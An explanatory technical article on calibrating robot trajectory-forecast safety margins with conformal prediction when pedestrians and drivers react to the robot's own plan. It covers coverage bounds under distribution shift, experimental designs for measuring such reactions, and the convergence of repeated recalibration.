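# Calibrating a robot's forecasts when other agents react to its plans

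## How a calibrated forecast enters a plan, and how the plan changes the forecast's errors

A robot that moves among pedestrians, cars or other robots has to forecast their motion to choose its own path. Every forecast has some error, so the robot's designer adds a safety margin around each forecast position. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that margin. It uses past forecast errors to calculate a bound that a new error will not exceed, with a chosen probability such as 0.9.

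The method works when future forecast errors resemble the recorded ones, but a robot's own driving among people can make them differ. A larger margin sends the robot along a different path, people who meet it there walk differently, and the size of the forecast errors changes. The designer therefore has to choose the margin based on behavior that partly depends on it.

### Forecaster, planner and calibration

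The forecaster takes the agents' positions up to now and predicts each agent's position at each of the next several time steps. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network for sequences that forecasts several pedestrians jointly, but the method allows any other forecaster in its place.

Lindemann and colleagues' planner uses model predictive control. At each time step, it finds the sequence of future steering and acceleration commands that minimizes a cost function, based for instance on the distance left to the goal, while keeping clear of the forecast positions. The robot carries out only the first command, observes where everyone has moved, then forecasts and plans again. Replanning helps because forecasts for the near future have smaller errors and so need smaller margins. Over 500 simulated runs,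 they measured an average cost of 367.1 for the planner that replanned and 414 for one that fixed its whole plan at the start.

The margin comes from split conformal prediction, the simplest form of a method that Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, trace to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the early 2000s. The designer splits the recorded data in two and trains the forecaster on one part. On the other part, the calibration data, the designer computes a forecast error score for each of n cases, usually the distance between forecast and actual position. After sorting the scores from smallest to largest, the designer takes as the margin r the score with rank

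k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the two largest scores are 1.2 and 1.5 metres, the margin is the second largest, 1.2 metres.

A counting argument shows why this works. If the new score and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged, then the new score is equally likely to take any of the twenty places when they are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the margin only if it is in place 19 or 20, so it stays within the margin with probability 18/20, or 0.9. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but the argument doesn't require independence. It also doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or that the forecaster is accurate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024)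 stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that coverage holds even for a model that fits the data very badly, though the margin will then be wide.

When a sample is too small, the failure is easy to see because the only valid margin is infinite. With eight scores and α = 0.1, for example, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, derives the general requirement n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which means at least nine scores when α = 0.1.

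Forecast errors within one trip through a crowd depend on each other, so the exchangeable unit has to be the episode, one complete run of the task. One way to handle this is to score each episode by its largest error. Lindemann and colleagues instead computed a separate margin for each time step and divided the permitted miss rate among the steps, since the chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the chances of a miss at each step. A rate of 0.05 over 20 steps leaves 0.0025 per step. With their 2,000 calibration trajectories, the margin for each step is then the 1,996th smallest score, only four places below the largest.

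### The margin as a planning constraint

The margin enters the optimization as a distance. If d is the distance that the robot must keep from a person, the planner requires, at every planned time step t,

‖x_t − ŷ_t‖ ≥ d + r,

where x_t is the robot's planned position and ŷ_t the forecast position of the person. When the forecast is off by at most r, the person stands at most r closer to the robot than the forecast, and at least d remains. The probability of keeping the safe distance is thus at least the probability that the actual motion stays inside the margin, as long as the optimization has a solution at every step. The converse does not hold: a pedestrian who strays from the forecast by more than r may well have strayed away from the robot, so a miss is not yet a near-collision.

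Lindemann and colleagues checked this in two simulators with a permitted miss rate of 0.05. In a scene with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside the margins at every step, where the guarantee required about 475. At an intersection in the driving simulator CARLA, the car came closer than the safe distance in one of 100 runs.

Both results explicitly assume that nothing the robot does changes the distribution of the other agents' trajectories. The justification given is that this is approximately true for a car that drives conservatively enough not to alter what pedestrians do, with the caveat that a robot too close to a pedestrian may violate the assumption. The experiments could not have exposed a violation because the robot's path was planned against previously recorded test trajectories, which could not change in response to the robot.

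### From margin to reaction and back

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. In their model, a pedestrian's next position depends on the pedestrian's current position, a random term that represents intentions, and the car's position and controls. The distribution of pedestrian trajectories, which they write as D(π), therefore depends on the car's policy π, the rule or fixed plan by which the car chooses its actions. The planner's constraint contains the margin r, so changing r changes the policy, and π(r) denotes the policy that results from planning with margin r.

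The margin r determines the policy π(r), and the other agents respond to that policy with behavior drawn from D(π(r)). Running the forecaster on this behavior produces a new set of error scores. The (1 − α) quantile of these scores, the value that a share 1 − α of them does not exceed, is the margin that would have been exactly right for the policy in use. The response curve T(r) gives this quantile for every r. Unless T(r) equals r, the robot is driving with a margin that is too small or too large for the way the other agents respond.

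Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, describe how this circular dependence usually arises. The first calibration data come from a planner with no margin, because none has been computed yet. The engineer computes a margin from those data and adds it to the planner, so the robot now follows a policy that appears in none of the calibration episodes. In the counting argument, the nineteen old scores come from D(π(0)) and the twentieth from D(π(r)), so the twentieth is no longer interchangeable with the rest and the figure of 18/20 is no longer justified. Binny and Dixit call the change an endogenous distribution shift; a plainer name is reaction-induced shift. The problem also arises among robots that cooperate. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, study teams that carry a load or track a target together,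 and conclude that the teams' margins "cannot generally be calibrated offline".

An invented case with simple numbers makes the circle easier to follow. A car crosses a square while a pedestrian walks across its path, and one crossing is one episode. The forecaster assumes that the pedestrian walks straight on. The real pedestrian swerves when the car comes close, and swerves less when it gives a wider berth, so the forecaster errs less when the car stays away. Let the safe distance d be 1 metre, the permitted miss rate 0.1, and the response curve, over the range of margins that matters,

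T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r metres.

The engineer collects the first episodes with r = 0. The car passes close, the pedestrian swerves hard, and calibration returns T(0) = 1.2 metres. With that margin installed, the car keeps 2.2 metres from the forecast position and the pedestrian hardly swerves. This calmer behavior requires a margin of only T(1.2) = 0.6 metres, so the crossing is safe but needlessly slow. If the engineer recalibrates and installs 0.6 metres, the car comes closer, the pedestrian swerves more, and the required margin rises to T(0.6) = 0.9 metres. The installed margin is now too small, and more than one crossing in ten produces a miss, although the engineer followed the calibration procedure correctly both times.

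The car's margin equals the margin that its own driving makes necessary only at r = 0.8, where T(0.8) = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. This is the settled margin r*, and repeated recalibration is one way to look for it.

| Margin in use (m) | Margin that would fit, T(r) (m) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | no protection against forecast errors |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | too many misses |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | settled |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | safe, but overcautious |

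In simulations, a margin that is calibrated once and then fixed can turn out too small or too large. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecaster that does not model this reaction. Calibrating on runs without any interaction gave a margin of about 0.54. When the car used that margin, the share of pedestrian trajectories inside it fell to nearly zero. Repeated recalibration brought the margin to about 0.78. In their second study, with one drone flying among five others, the fixed margin was too large, at about 1.31 metres compared with about 1 metre after repeated recalibration. The direction of the error depends largely on how much swerving the calibration episodes contain. Data from an empty road contain none, which makes the margin too small. If the car brushes past people during calibration, they swerve too much and the margin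 comes out too large.

### Shifts that the robot does not cause

Forecast errors also change for reasons unrelated to the robot's plan. For example, rain makes people hurry, and a football match fills the square. Lindemann and colleagues' survey lists new weather, new traffic scenarios and the gap between simulator and reality as typical causes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses such changes with a method for planning among agents whose behavior differs from the training data. The method enlarges the margin to allow for the difference between deployment conditions and a generative model of the environment.

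The wider literature on prediction calls such shifts exogenous, and calls shifts caused by using a prediction endogenous. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions. An ageing population changes the model's data whether or not any hospital uses the model, so that shift is exogenous. If a high-risk prediction leads doctors to intervene early, the resulting change in the data is endogenous because it comes from using the model.

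The two kinds of shift call for different remedies. An engineer can correct for rain by recording new episodes in it and recomputing the margin once, because the rain does not respond to the new margin. When other agents react to the robot's plans, however, each correction of the margin changes the behavior the engineer has just measured. This reaction-induced shift stops when the policy stops changing. Episodes recorded under one frozen policy all come from the same D(π), and a further episode under that policy is exchangeable with them, provided that outside conditions have not changed in the meantime.

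*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) observes that shifts in practice are rarely of only one kind. It models each round's data as a combination of a response to the deployed model and outside drift, with a weight between 0 and 1 that sets their relative strength. For example, an engineer who sees errors grow after installing a new margin in November cannot tell from the scores alone whether pedestrians are reacting to the car or to the early dusk.

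### How much coverage a shift can cost

When the calibration and deployment distributions differ, the probability that the score is at most r can fall by no more than the total variation distance between them. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any single event. If the probability is 0.90 under the calibration distribution and the distance is 0.12, the probability in deployment is at least 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. Correia and Louizos (2025) prove this bound in a few lines in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, averaging over the random calibration sample.

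Barber and colleagues prove a more general result, in which every calibration case may have a different distribution. For independent cases, their bound allows coverage to drop by up to about twice the distance, because the proof swaps a calibration case with the new case, which disturbs both positions. When all calibration episodes come from one policy, the simpler bound applies and the factor of two is unnecessary. Barber and colleagues also show that measuring the distance between error scores instead of whole trajectories can tighten the bound, because the distance between scores is never larger and is often much smaller. For example, if pedestrians take a different route around the car but the forecaster errs as much as before, coverage does not drop.

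The bound can be tightened further because coverage depends only on events of the form "score at most r". The largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is therefore enough to bound the difference in coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives coverage bounds from this distance and finds them generally tighter than those from total variation.

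These bounds have limited practical use for a planner. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will lower or raise coverage. In the invented crossing, it does both in turn. Correia and Louizos add that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without the densities of both distributions. For a new policy, the engineer also has no scores from that policy until the robot has driven with it.

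The engineer also cannot always compensate by calibrating more strictly. If the distance is 0.04, calibrating for a miss rate of 0.06 restores a coverage of 0.90. If it is 0.12, the calibration would need a coverage of 1.02, which is impossible, so no finite margin gives the desired guarantee. A stricter calibration also gives a larger r, which changes the policy and therefore the distance. When the shift comes from outside, recalibrating does not change the distance.

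### Coverage on average and coverage for the sample in hand

Even without any shift, "a new score stays within the margin with probability 0.9" can refer to an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn, or to the one sample the engineer has. In the counting argument, the calibration scores and the new score are random together, so the 0.9 is the average, which statisticians call marginal coverage. But the engineer uses one sample for every later trip. If that sample happened to contain unusually predictable pedestrians, the margin is too small on all of those trips.

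For continuous scores, the margin's true coverage follows an exact beta distribution across calibration samples, as Lindemann and colleagues explain in their survey. With 19 episodes and rank 18, the mean coverage is 0.90, but about 42 percent of calibration samples give a margin with true coverage below 0.90, and about 8 percent give one below 0.80. With 1,000 episodes, the typical deviation from the mean falls to about one percentage point.

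The stronger, calibration-conditional guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample, the margin computed from that sample has a coverage of at least 1 − α. Here δ is the calibration failure probability. This guarantee requires a higher rank. Cherenson and Panagou use the exact rule, which picks the smallest rank k for which B is at most k − 1 with probability at least 1 − δ, where B is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α. They point out that this needs independent and identically distributed scores, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

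With 100 episodes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule selects the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which the ordinary formula selects. It also requires at least 29 episodes, up from 9. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler and looser correction, which lowers the permitted miss rate by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) before calibration. With 1,000 episodes, the rate falls from 0.10 to about 0.061. With 100 episodes, the correction is 0.12, which is larger than the permitted miss rate, so it yields no usable margin.

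A small δ protects only against bad luck in sampling. In the invented crossing, an engineer who records ten thousand episodes with r = 0 will know T(0) almost perfectly and can be nearly certain that 1.2 metres covers nine crossings in ten for a car that drives with no margin, but none of those episodes shows how pedestrians react to a car with a margin of 1.2 metres.

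## Measuring how strongly other agents react to the robot

Recalibrating a planner takes time and driving episodes, so the engineer should first check whether the reaction is large enough to matter. To do this, the engineer can compare forecast error scores under the policy that produced the calibration data with scores under the policy the robot will follow in use. If the share of scores above the margin hardly differs between the two, ordinary calibration is good enough.

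### Why recorded motion cannot show a reaction

The easiest test is to run the new planner in a simulation that replays a public dataset of recorded pedestrians or traffic, but this cannot measure reactions to the robot. The recorded people follow the same path whether the planner steers the robot three metres away from them or straight through them.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, found that tests on fixed recordings can be misleading. They evaluated eight forecasters on recordings from a traffic simulator, and then again inside the simulator, where a car used the forecasts to drive and other road users responded to it. They paired each forecaster with each of two planners and ran each pair through 50 scenarios. The average forecast error on the recordings had no significant correlation with driving performance, a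 score combining safety, speed and smoothness, but the average error during driving correlated strongly with it.

Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0 percent of the mismatch to the missing interaction for one planner, and 70.3 percent for the other. These figures are inexact because they are ratios of changes in a correlation coefficient across only eight forecasters. The contributions also overlap, since allowing each forecaster several candidate paths accounts for another 70 percent for the first planner.

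A closed-loop test, in which the robot carries out plans based on the forecasts and continues from wherever they take it, does not necessarily include other agents' reactions. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) ran forecasters and planners together in 50 interactive driving scenes but replayed all other traffic from recordings, so that every forecaster faced the same behavior. The average error of one forecaster, Wayformer, was 0.57 metres on the wider dataset and 0.87 metres in these scenes. The replayed traffic could not react to the robot, so reactions cannot explain the increase. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute it mainly to the scenes being harder.

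Replay remains common even among researchers who model reactions. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reacting agents but tests with replayed ones, because with reacting agents the results would depend on the quality of the agent model as well as the forecaster. That is reasonable for testing a forecaster, but replay removes the effect a calibration engineer wants to measure. *nuPlan-R* (2025) provides simulated drivers that learned their reactions from data. Most of the earlier benchmarks it surveys use replayed traffic or a simple car-following rule, which lets a driver brake or accelerate but not swerve.

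### Paired episodes in simulation

In a simulator with reacting agents, the engineer can run each encounter twice, once with the robot's old policy and once with the new one, and record the difference in forecast error score. Both runs use the same starting positions, destinations and random numbers that represent the pedestrians' intentions. Each pedestrian needs a separate stream of random numbers. Otherwise, an extra decision by one pedestrian changes the numbers the others receive, and the two runs also differ by chance.

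For coverage, the average difference matters less than the number of episodes that cross the margin. Suppose that among n pairs, b episodes stay inside the margin under the old policy but miss under the new one, and c do the reverse. The estimated change in the miss rate is (b − c)/n, with standard error

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the invented crossing, the engineer calibrated a margin of 0.6 metres on episodes driven with a 1.2-metre margin. Suppose 400 paired episodes compare the two policies, and 40 scores exceed 0.6 metres under the old policy and 72 under the new one. Suppose also that 44 episodes changed from covered to missed and 12 from missed to covered. The miss rate then rose by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Without pairing, the same precision would require about 710 episodes per policy.

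Running the pairs again with the reactions switched off provides a control. Any change that remains has another source, such as the robot meeting different people or the forecaster using the robot's position as an input. *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2021) tested its robot both in a crowd that followed a recording, and so could not react, and in one steered by a collision-avoidance rule called ORCA.

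Any simulated test is limited because a programmer or a training set determined how people react. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, compared a neural forecaster with the assumption that people keep their current velocity. The constant-velocity assumption was more accurate among simulated ORCA agents. The neural forecaster was more accurate among three cooperative people in a laboratory, where a single sample from it was off by 0.357 metres on average, compared with 0.389 metres for the constant-velocity assumption. A simulator that ranks two forecasters wrongly can also get the size of a reaction wrong, so a simulated paired test is better at showing that a field test is worthwhile than at replacing one.

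### Randomized episodes with people

The engineer cannot rerun an episode with a real pedestrian who has the same intentions, so the comparison has to be between groups of episodes. Before each episode, a random draw decides which policy the robot follows. Rain, dusk and football crowds then affect both groups equally on average, so the engineer is unlikely to mistake their effects for a reaction to the robot. The engineer needs to count misses against the same margin in both groups, even though the planner uses different margins. Otherwise, the difference in misses would reflect the change in margin as well as any change in behavior.

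*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) is a good model for laboratory experiments. In its first study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. Each person encountered the robot under five navigation algorithms, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. The statistical analysis accounted for the order and for differences between people, because 225 trials with 45 people provide less information than 225 trials with a different person each time.

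Participants accelerated and braked significantly more when the robot's algorithm only avoided collisions than when it signaled on which side the robot would pass. Goyal and colleagues did not report forecast error scores, but their robot forecast that people would move at constant velocity, which is wrong whenever a person speeds up, slows down or turns. The algorithms would therefore probably have required different margins. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second and the participants came from a university, so the size of the effect may be different in a busy square.

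The engineer could compare the full distributions of scores from the two policies by their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. With 200 episodes per policy, however, that distance must exceed about 0.136 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Comparing only the two policies' shares of misses at the installed margin is a more sensitive test of coverage.

### How people change course around robots and automated vehicles

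The best recent field evidence is *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026), which analyzes four datasets of robots in public spaces in Europe, North America and Asia. Pedestrians gave the fastest robots, which mostly drove at about 5.4 kilometres per hour, up to 0.23 metres more room than they gave other pedestrians. In dense crowds the difference shrank to 0.05 metres. In another dataset, where the robot's speed varied widely, clearance grew by about 0.4 metres for each additional metre per second of speed at low and medium density, and by half as much in dense crowds.

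A planner with a larger margin often slows down to keep its distance, and this change in speed can influence people. Yet pedestrians turned and accelerated around robots much as they did around each other. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues infer that people adjust early and gently. If so, a forecast made before the adjustment can be wrong by a few decimetres even though nobody swerves. The data are observational, and the robots differed in appearance and location as well as speed, so the figures do not measure how people respond to a change in a robot's policy.

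Pedestrians may avoid a robot, ignore it or approach it, and *PeRoI* (2025), a dataset of pedestrians near stationary and moving robots, labels these reactions separately. Drivers may also come closer. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found that drivers cut in front of Waymo cars with a median gap of 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres for human-driven cars. They compared 706 lane changes in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars, and the difference remained when they restricted the comparison to similar speeds.

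Drivers may expect the automated car to brake for them. But Alhuraish and colleagues point out that the Waymo car also keeps a larger following distance than human drivers do, which may create the openings. Every recording in the dataset comes from a car driving under one policy, and nobody can separate the two explanations without episodes under a second.

Human reactions can also depend on how many automated vehicles are present. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, a higher share of automated trucks cut the time that human drivers spent at short following gaps from 28.5 to 18.1 percent. The effect may be reversed on real roads, according to the paper, because field studies of light trucks report the opposite difference in gaps. A test with one robot therefore may not predict how other agents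 behave around fifty.

### How many episodes a test needs

If the true coverage is p, the measured coverage over n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 episodes and p = 0.90, that is 0.021. A fall from 0.90 to 0.88 is smaller than one standard error, so 200 episodes are too few to detect it reliably. The table gives the approximate number of episodes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.90, using a one-sided test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

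| Coverage after the change of policy | Episodes, compared with a fixed 0.90 | Episodes per policy, randomized comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 70 | 155 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 540 |
| 0.88 | 1,470 | 3,020 |

The smaller episode counts in the middle column assume that the margin's coverage was exactly 0.90 before the change. The true coverage of a margin computed from 100 calibration episodes has a standard deviation of about 0.03 across calibration samples. Sampling error in a 200-episode test raises the total standard deviation to about 0.036, so a measured coverage of 0.85 may reflect an unlucky calibration sample even if the other agents did not react. The randomized comparison avoids this problem because it tests both policies with the same margin.

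A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Poddar and colleagues found no significant difference in safety or travel time between their forecasters, but they had 20 trials per forecaster with cooperative people and 10 in each of the other conditions. Before deciding that the reaction can be ignored, the engineer should look at the confidence interval for the change in the miss rate. An interval from −1 to +2 percentage points may justify keeping the old calibration, but one from −6 to +9 is too wide to show whether the reaction matters.

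### Reading misses and collisions

If there are more misses than permitted, the margin is too small for how people now behave. If there are far fewer misses, the margin is too large, and the robot gives up speed for protection it does not need. The same reaction can cause both problems, as in the invented crossing, where an engineer who looks only for excess misses would notice that 0.6 metres is too small but not that 1.2 metres is too large.

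Without a shift, coverage should not be much above the target either. Lindemann and colleagues' survey gives an upper bound for continuous scores: under exchangeability, average coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores. With 100 scores and α = 0.1, average coverage lies between 0.90 and 0.91. Measured coverage of 0.97 over several hundred episodes therefore needs an explanation, but the cause may not be other agents reacting to the robot. Coverage also exceeds the target when a method divides the permitted miss rate among many time steps.

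The scores from the new policy also show how far off the margin is. Applying the rank formula to them gives an estimate of T(r). Estimates at two margins give the average slope of the response curve between those margins, which is a first indication of how repeated recalibration will behave.

Collision counts are a poor substitute for this measurement. If the true collision rate is q, the probability of 300 episodes without a collision is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent at q = 0.01. So 300 episodes without a collision show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent. A single collision in those 300 episodes raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 episodes without a collision.

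A robot can have a very low collision rate even when its forecasts have poor coverage, because people get out of its way. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers who walked beside delivery robots in crowded streets saw pedestrians sidestep at the last moment. The robots stood about knee-high, few people looked down, and near-collisions were frequent. A forecast can miss a sudden sidestep without any collision being recorded. Suppose a robot's forecasts miss in 30 percent of its episodes and one miss in a hundred ends in contact. The robot still has a 41 percent chance of completing 300 episodes without a collision.

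Collisions can also happen without forecast misses. When Bouzidi and colleagues gave their simpler planner perfect forecasts, it still caused collisions in 12 percent of the 50 scenes, because it penalizes closeness but does not forbid it. A test should therefore record collisions, near-collisions and forecast misses separately. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both collisions and intrusions into the paths that people went on to take. Its robot had 3.72 times fewer collisions than the previous best method, but only 2.43 times fewer intrusions.

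### When people get used to the robot

A reaction measured in the first week may not last. In *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020), participants waited longer before crossing when the traffic included automated vehicles, which the paper attributes to unfamiliarity. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), also a virtual-reality study, found that people's past walking and crossing habits did not significantly predict how they behaved around automated vehicles. It concludes that experience with the vehicles matters more.

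*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) describes the same difficulty for robots on a campus, where people keep refining their behavior after the novelty of a first encounter, and students who never joined a study meet the robots anyway. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which prior exposure reduced the distance people kept from a robot.

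Habituation makes D(π) change over weeks even when the policy π stays frozen. Episodes from March and May are then not exchangeable, and a large calibration set from the first month can give precise estimates of behavior that has since disappeared. To track this change, the engineer can run an unchanged reference policy in a small random share of episodes. Suppose the miss rate under the reference policy is 10 percent in the first week and 16 percent in the eighth, while under the new policy it is 14 and 20 percent. The steady four-point gap is the reaction to the new policy, and the six-point rise under both policies is habituation, possibly mixed with a change of season.

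With 200 episodes per policy each week, the standard error of the gap is more than three points, so one week of data is not enough to establish the gap. Pooling the eight weekly comparisons reduces the error to a little over one point.

Randomizing the policy by episode does not measure how people adapt to a single policy over time, because people who meet both policies learn to expect the mixture. If drivers cut in front of automated cars because they have learned that these cars always yield, a bolder policy in half of the episodes will not show what drivers would learn from a fleet that always drives boldly. Measuring that slower reaction requires assigning policies to whole sites for weeks at a time. The independent units are then the sites rather than the episodes, so ten squares with a thousand episodes each give ten observations of how a neighborhood adapts.

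## Recalibrating under the deployed planner until the margin settles

If people react strongly enough to matter, the engineer can record new episodes with the current margin installed, compute a new margin from them, install it, and repeat until the margin stops changing. Binny and Dixit turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it in simulation. The algorithm needs no model of how people react, but the robot has to drive with every intermediate margin, and some of them may be too small.

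### The procedure step by step

Binny and Dixit's robot forecasts ten time steps ahead and has a separate margin for each look-ahead step. An episode's score for a look-ahead step is the largest error in that episode among forecasts made that many steps ahead.

1. Deploy the planner with the current margin, which is zero in the first round.
2. Record a batch of complete episodes and compute their forecast error scores.
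3. Sort the scores and take the one at the rank that split conformal prediction prescribes. This measured margin is an estimate of T(r).
4. Install a weighted average of the old and measured margins, (1 − w) × old + w × measured, where the weight w lies between 0 and 1.
5. Stop if the margin has barely changed. Otherwise start the next round.

The averaging in step 4 is called smoothing, and w = 1 means no smoothing. The paper gives two versions of the stopping rule. The algorithm listing compares the measured margin with the installed one, while the text compares two successive installed margins. The first version is safer when w is small. In the invented crossing with w = 0.05, the first round moves the installed margin only from 0 to 0.06 metres. Under the second version, a threshold of 0.1 metres would end the procedure immediately, although the measured margin is 1.2 metres.

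Without smoothing, the margin for the crossing with T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r takes the values 0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.75, 0.825 and so on. Each round halves the margin's distance from its settled value of 0.8 metres and moves it to the other side of that value. After ten rounds, the margin is within a millimetre of 0.8 metres.

Before the margin settles, every second margin is too small. When the car uses a margin of 0.6 metres, the required margin is 0.9 metres. In the paired test described earlier, 18 percent of crossings at 0.6 metres produced a miss, while the engineer had permitted 10 percent. Stopping after two rounds therefore leaves the car less safe than stopping after one.

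### When repetition converges

Repetition converges in this example because the required margin moves by only half as much as the installed one. In general, the loop gain κ bounds this movement:

|T(r) − T(r′)| ≤ κ |r − r′| for any two margins r and r′.

One round without smoothing changes the distance to the settled margin r* from |r − r*| to |T(r) − T(r*)|, since T(r*) = r*. The new distance is at most κ|r − r*|, so the distance shrinks every round if κ is below 1. In that case there is also exactly one settled margin, by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

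Binny and Dixit bound the loop gain by the product of two Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how much an output changes per unit change in input. The first limits how far the planner and the people around it shift the distribution of trajectories per unit change in the margin. The second limits how far calibration shifts the calculated margin per unit change in that distribution. Binny and Dixit measure changes in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance episodes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the constants were 0.6 and 0.9, their product would be 0.54, and each round would remove at least 46 percent of the margin's remaining distance from its settled value.

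The argument comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that change what they predict, like the hospital readmission forecasts mentioned earlier. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from deploying it returns the same model. The settled margin is the equivalent for a planner. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if changing the model changes the data little enough and the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved.

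They also show that retraining can fail if even one of these conditions does not hold. In their simplest counterexample, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

A planner that switches between maneuvers can behave the same way. Suppose the car passes in front of the pedestrian when its margin is below 0.7 metres, and otherwise waits and passes behind. If passing in front requires a margin of 1.0 metre and passing behind requires 0.4, every margin leads to a maneuver that requires a different one, and recalibration alternates between 1.0 and 0.4. Binny and Dixit's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that small changes in the margin cause only small changes in trajectories. They justify this assumption for planners whose constraints vary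 without abrupt switching, but driving in traffic involves many either-or decisions.

Binny and Dixit's assumption about calibration is also stronger than it looks. They argue that the second constant is at most 1 under mild conditions. That is right if all episodes' scores shift by about the same amount, but the Wasserstein distance averages the shift across episodes, and a few episodes can move a quantile a long way. Suppose 91 of 100 episodes have a score of 0.5 metres and nine have a score of 1.5 metres. With a permitted miss rate of 0.1, the required margin is 0.5 metres. If two of the 91 scores increase to 1.5 metres, the average score rises by only 0.02 metres, but the required margin rises by 1 metre, fifty times as much.

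Perdomo and colleagues' theory contains the same difficulty. They prove that retraining can fail, however weakly the data respond, when the loss has no curvature. The loss that a quantile minimizes is of this kind because it consists of two straight lines. The margin is steadier when many scores lie close to it. An engineer can roughly check this by computing the margin for permitted miss rates of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. If the three margins are far apart, a small change in behavior can move the margin a lot.

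### What smoothing can and cannot fix

Smoothing helps when the required margin falls steeply as the installed margin grows. For a pedestrian who reacts three times as strongly as the first one, T(r) = 2 − 1.5r, with margins kept at or above zero. The settled margin is again 0.8 metres, but plain repetition starting from 0 never reaches it. The margin goes to 2, then back to 0 because 2 − 3 is negative, so the car alternates indefinitely between driving with no protection and keeping two metres that it does not need. Smoothing with a weight of 0.4 on the measured margin reaches the settled margin in the first round, since 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

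If s is the slope of the response curve near the settled margin, one round with weight w multiplies the remaining distance by

1 − w(1 − s).

The procedure converges if this factor is between −1 and 1. If the factor is negative, successive margins alternate between above and below the settled margin.

| Slope of T(r) | Factor per round, no smoothing | Factor per round, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
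| −1.5 | −1.5, no convergence | 0, settled in one round |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| +1.5 | 1.5, no convergence | 1.2, no convergence |

No weight helps when the slope is above +1. The old margin and the measured one then lie on the same side of the settled margin, with the measured one farther away, so every average of them is farther away than the old margin. On a falling curve they lie on opposite sides, so an average can come closer to the settled margin. With T(r) = 1.5r − 0.4, whose settled margin is also 0.8, plain repetition from 0.9 metres leads to 0.95 and then 1.025. A weight of 0.4 leads to 0.92 and then 0.944, which still moves away from 0.8, but more slowly.

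A rising curve is plausible in traffic. Alhuraish and colleagues suggested that the longer following distance of Waymo cars may let other drivers cut in. If the forecaster fails to predict these cut-ins, a larger margin leads to larger gaps, more cut-ins and a still larger required margin.

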